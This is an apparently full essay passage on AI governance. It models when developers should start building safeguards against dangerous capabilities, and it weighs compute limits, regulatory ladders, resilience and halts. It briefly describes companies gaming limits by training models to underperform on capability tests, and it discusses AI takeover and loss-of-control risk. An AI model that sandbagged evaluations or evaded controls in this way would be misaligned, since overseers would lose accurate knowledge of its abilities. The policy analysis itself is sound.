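The test uses an imaginary developer whose best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. Its planners expect the horizon to double every seven months and a dangerous ability to appear at 578 hours, midway on a logarithmic scale between a working month and a working year. They therefore expect the ability in month 36. The safeguard against it takes 12 months to build.

A developer that relies only on a date promises to have the safeguard ready by month 30, six months before it expects the danger. A developer that relies only on a capability threshold starts work only when a model shows the dangerous ability, and holds the model back until the safeguard is ready. A developer that relies only on an indicator starts work when the indicator reaches 131 hours, the level that the safety-margin formula gives for these expectations with checks every three months.

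Under the combined plan, the developer has already chosen suppliers, hired a core team and rehearsed, so only six months of work remain. The plan's trigger is 28 hours, which leaves time to finish that work even if danger begins at a working month (167 hours) and growth is twice as fast as expected.

In the early-breakthrough future, the horizon follows the trend but the danger appears in month 12, two years early, when the horizon is only 52 hours. In the late-breakthrough future, the danger appears in month 60. In the faster-growth future, the horizon doubles every 3.5 months and reaches 578 hours in month 18. In the broken-index future, by month 3 the tasks are too easy to measure the horizon, and the danger appears in month 36 as expected.

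The table shows how early or late the safeguard is, assuming each developer does only what its rule requires. The dollar figures are the cost of running a finished safeguard before anyone needs it, at an illustrative $50 million a month.

| Future | Date alone | Threshold alone | Indicator alone | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breakthrough | 18 months late | 12 months late | 24 months late | Just in time |
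| Late breakthrough | 30 months early, $1.5 billion | 12 months late | 24 months early, $1.2 billion | 48 months early, $2.4 billion |
| Faster growth | 12 months late | 12 months late | 6 months late | 9 months early, $450 million |
| Broken index | 6 months early, $300 million | 12 months late | Work never starts | 27 months early, $1.35 billion |

Some late results are more dangerous than others. A developer with only a capability threshold has to delay its model by a year in every future, but it doesn't release the model unprotected. If the developer has only a date or an indicator, nothing stops it from releasing the model unprotected.

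The combined plan's false alarms are by far the most expensive, at $4.2 billion over the four futures, compared with $1.8 billion for the date. But the date leaves 30 months unprotected. If each of those months carries $1 billion in expected damage, the illustrative figure used earlier, the extra $2.4 billion is well spent.

The combined plan succeeds largely because of early preparation. Without that preparation, the safeguard would be six months late for the early breakthrough. The plan also benefits from lucky timing, since a breakthrough in month 9 would come three months before the safeguard was ready. The capability threshold would then require the developer to withhold the model for those three months, provided that tests detected the ability. If they didn't, the next dated review would be the only remaining chance to detect it.

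Real models are already past this trigger, so a developer that adopted the plan today would have to start building at once.

### The faster-growth future, month by month

At the first check, in month 3, the developer following the combined plan measures a horizon of 29 hours instead of the expected 22. This exceeds the trigger of 28 hours, so the developer starts building. At the scheduled review in month 6, the horizon is 52 hours. The reviewers cut their estimate of the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 and decide to meet every three months instead of every six, which keeps growth between reviews at about 1.8-fold.

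The safeguard is ready in month 9, when the horizon is 95 hours, and the developer can leave it switched off for now.

A developer relying on the indicator alone starts work in month 12, when its check shows a horizon of 172 hours. The danger appears in month 18, when the safeguard is half built, and models' horizon more than triples before the developer finishes in month 24. The developer with a deadline of month 30 starts its 12 months of work in month 18, just as the danger appears.

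In the broken-index future, the developer following the combined plan also starts building in month 3, but only because it has no usable measurement and defaults to caution. That default accounts for most of the resulting $1.35 billion cost. A second measure, chosen before the first failed, could have avoided much of it.

### Stricter duties as risk rises

Anthropic's proposed "regulatory ladder" also makes duties depend on risk. In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic argues that today's models need transparency and basic oversight, while more capable ones will need rigorous outside testing and closer government supervision. The most advanced might need rules like those for nuclear energy or finance. Anthropic wants to manage the risks without unnecessarily limiting AI's benefits or slowing democracies relative to autocracies.

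In July the company counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting its goal of setting out such proposals. The framework includes several parts of the combined plan. Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, and more often if progress accelerates. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covers, and a capability threshold might eventually replace the compute threshold.

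But neither document gives a measured level at which a government should move to the next rung. A government also needs lead time to pass laws and hire inspectors. If it waits until models clearly need stricter rules, it will be as late as the developer with only a capability threshold. It could use an indicator to decide when to start preparing the next rung.

Anthropic has since set a goal of publishing proposals on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explaining why it decided not to. It reasons that automated research could make AI progress too fast for governance to keep up. Yet it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so this speedup may begin at about the time the proposals are due.

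### Limiting compute or judging risk

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", wants governments to slow development directly. Its 2026 plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", centers on an agreement between the United States and China. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and pause development in the mid-2030s, when models are as capable as human geniuses, to work on alignment. The technology to verify compliance without mutual trust would take one to two years to develop.

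AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes what the United States could do alone. The simplest option is to temporarily stop improving frontier models. Another is to require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. This would remove most of the incentive to pass off capabilities research as safety work, because competitors would benefit from it too.

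The group also suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of the newest model's time horizon. If they doubled every 1.8 months, it would have about a thirtieth, so the rule becomes stricter when progress speeds up.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The group suggests a limit this high because it puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if development continues at full speed, and doubts that the United States could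 get that chance below about 40 percent by acting alone while staying ahead of China. The group offers these figures as examples and stresses that it is uncertain about them.

Compute limits are a workable substitute for risk estimates while good assessors are scarce. Auditors can check how a company uses its chips, and officials can't easily manipulate the limit to punish a company they dislike. Risk estimates depend much more on judgment, and companies will press assessors for favorable ones.

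But limiting compute to a fixed share adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A compute limit also gives a company no reason to choose a safer but less efficient method, or to withdraw a model that has misbehaved. In the combined plan, the limit would work best as the government's fallback when nobody can measure the risk.

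### Defenses for when an ability spreads

Safeguards at one company do little once anyone can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that restricting AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm a given AI capability can cause.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains how governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous AI ability before it becomes widely available. At first, only a company with a huge computing cluster might be able to train a model that helps a novice attack the power grid, but the cost of matching that model falls quickly. Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of such an ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments and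 companies can use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software and stockpile protective equipment. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases or forecasting the ability sooner.

The buffer may be short. Toner writes that an ability that first required a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Anthropic warns in its framework that surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build. A government that waits for the ability to appear before building these defenses will therefore probably be late, which is a reason to build them under any forecast.

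Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further, arguing that resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they think the pace of change in people and organizations will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology does. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay adds that controls on access depend on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat them, and a society that had neglected its other defenses would suffer more. They also fear that governments would keep adding restrictions, from licenses for models to limits on what researchers may publish.

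Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest for a breakthrough whose timing nobody predicted correctly, because better-defended hospitals and power grids help whenever it comes. It is weaker on speed. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and that resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

Resilience also helps less if the AI system itself is the threat. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people, and Anthropic admits that ideas for resilience against loss of control are less developed. The plan still has to rely mainly on what developers do before they train or use a model to address that danger.

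### Complexity and gaming

A plan with five parts gives companies more definitions to dispute and regulators more to check. It may also be unnecessary, since in the test, a developer that simply promised the safeguard for month 12 and started work at once would have been on time in all four futures, at slightly lower cost than the combined plan.

The simple promise does so well because the models start close to the trigger. If they started at a two-hour horizon and followed the trend, they would take almost 27 months to reach the trigger. The developer with the simple promise would then finish its safeguard about 21 months before the combined plan required it, at an extra cost of about $1 billion. The indicator is useful for dangers that still seem far off, but when a danger may be near, a developer should skip the indicator and start work.

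Sarma and colleagues object to automatic triggers more generally. They point out that AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to guide regular assessments. The combined plan partly meets this objection because its indicator triggers only preparation.

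Companies could also game every part of the plan. The AI Futures Project warns that under a compute limit, a company might have an outside firm generate training data with the company's own models and then buy the data back. It could also stockpile data in advance, or train its models to do badly on the tests that determine how strict the limit is. The group proposes banning purchases of AI-generated data, placing auditors inside the companies, and having testers train models further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability.

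Using several measures makes cheating harder only if the measures have independent sources. If the index, the capability tests and the risk report all rely on data the company selects, one omission can distort all three.

### When no margin is enough

People who favor a halt argue that AI which speeds up AI research could outrun any safety margin. If each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the crossing-time formula from earlier never exceeds

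*D*/ln(1/*r*),

however many doublings the margin contains. With a doubling time *D* of 3.6 months that shrinks by 10 percent each time, even an infinite margin gives only 34 months of warning. If it shrinks by 20 percent, the limit is 16 months. At 30 percent it is 10 months, less than a 12-month safeguard needs.

The time horizon record is less extreme so far. Between 2024 and November 2026, the doubling time shrank by roughly 8 percent per doubling, which would put the limit at about three and a half years. That estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period, and the acceleration could increase. If several threats arrived within a few years, Toner wouldn't "particularly like our chances" even if the buffers were used well.

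A halt still requires a decision about when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow development aggressively by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about how much slowing aggressively today would help. Waiting until everyone agrees that this point has been reached is risky, because more dangerous milestones may have passed by then.

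A halt by one country would also help only for a limited time. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped. An international halt could last for years or even decades, but unused computing power might accumulate and make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

The combined plan can require a developer to stop training more capable models whenever finishing the safeguard would take longer than the time left before models reach a dangerous level, at the latest pace of progress. At the recent pace, the best models are about 7.4 months away from a working-month horizon. If that is the dangerous level, a developer with six months of work left on the safeguard has about six weeks to spare, and one with 12 months left would have to stop now. A developer can adopt this rule voluntarily, but only governments can impose it on rivals.

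If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, nobody knows how long the remaining work will take, so the condition requires a halt as soon as the danger is credibly close. Whether development can continue under the plan therefore depends more on whether adequate safeguards are possible than on the forecast. Someone who thinks researchers can't yet make highly capable AI safe would have to stop, while someone who trusts the existing methods could continue.
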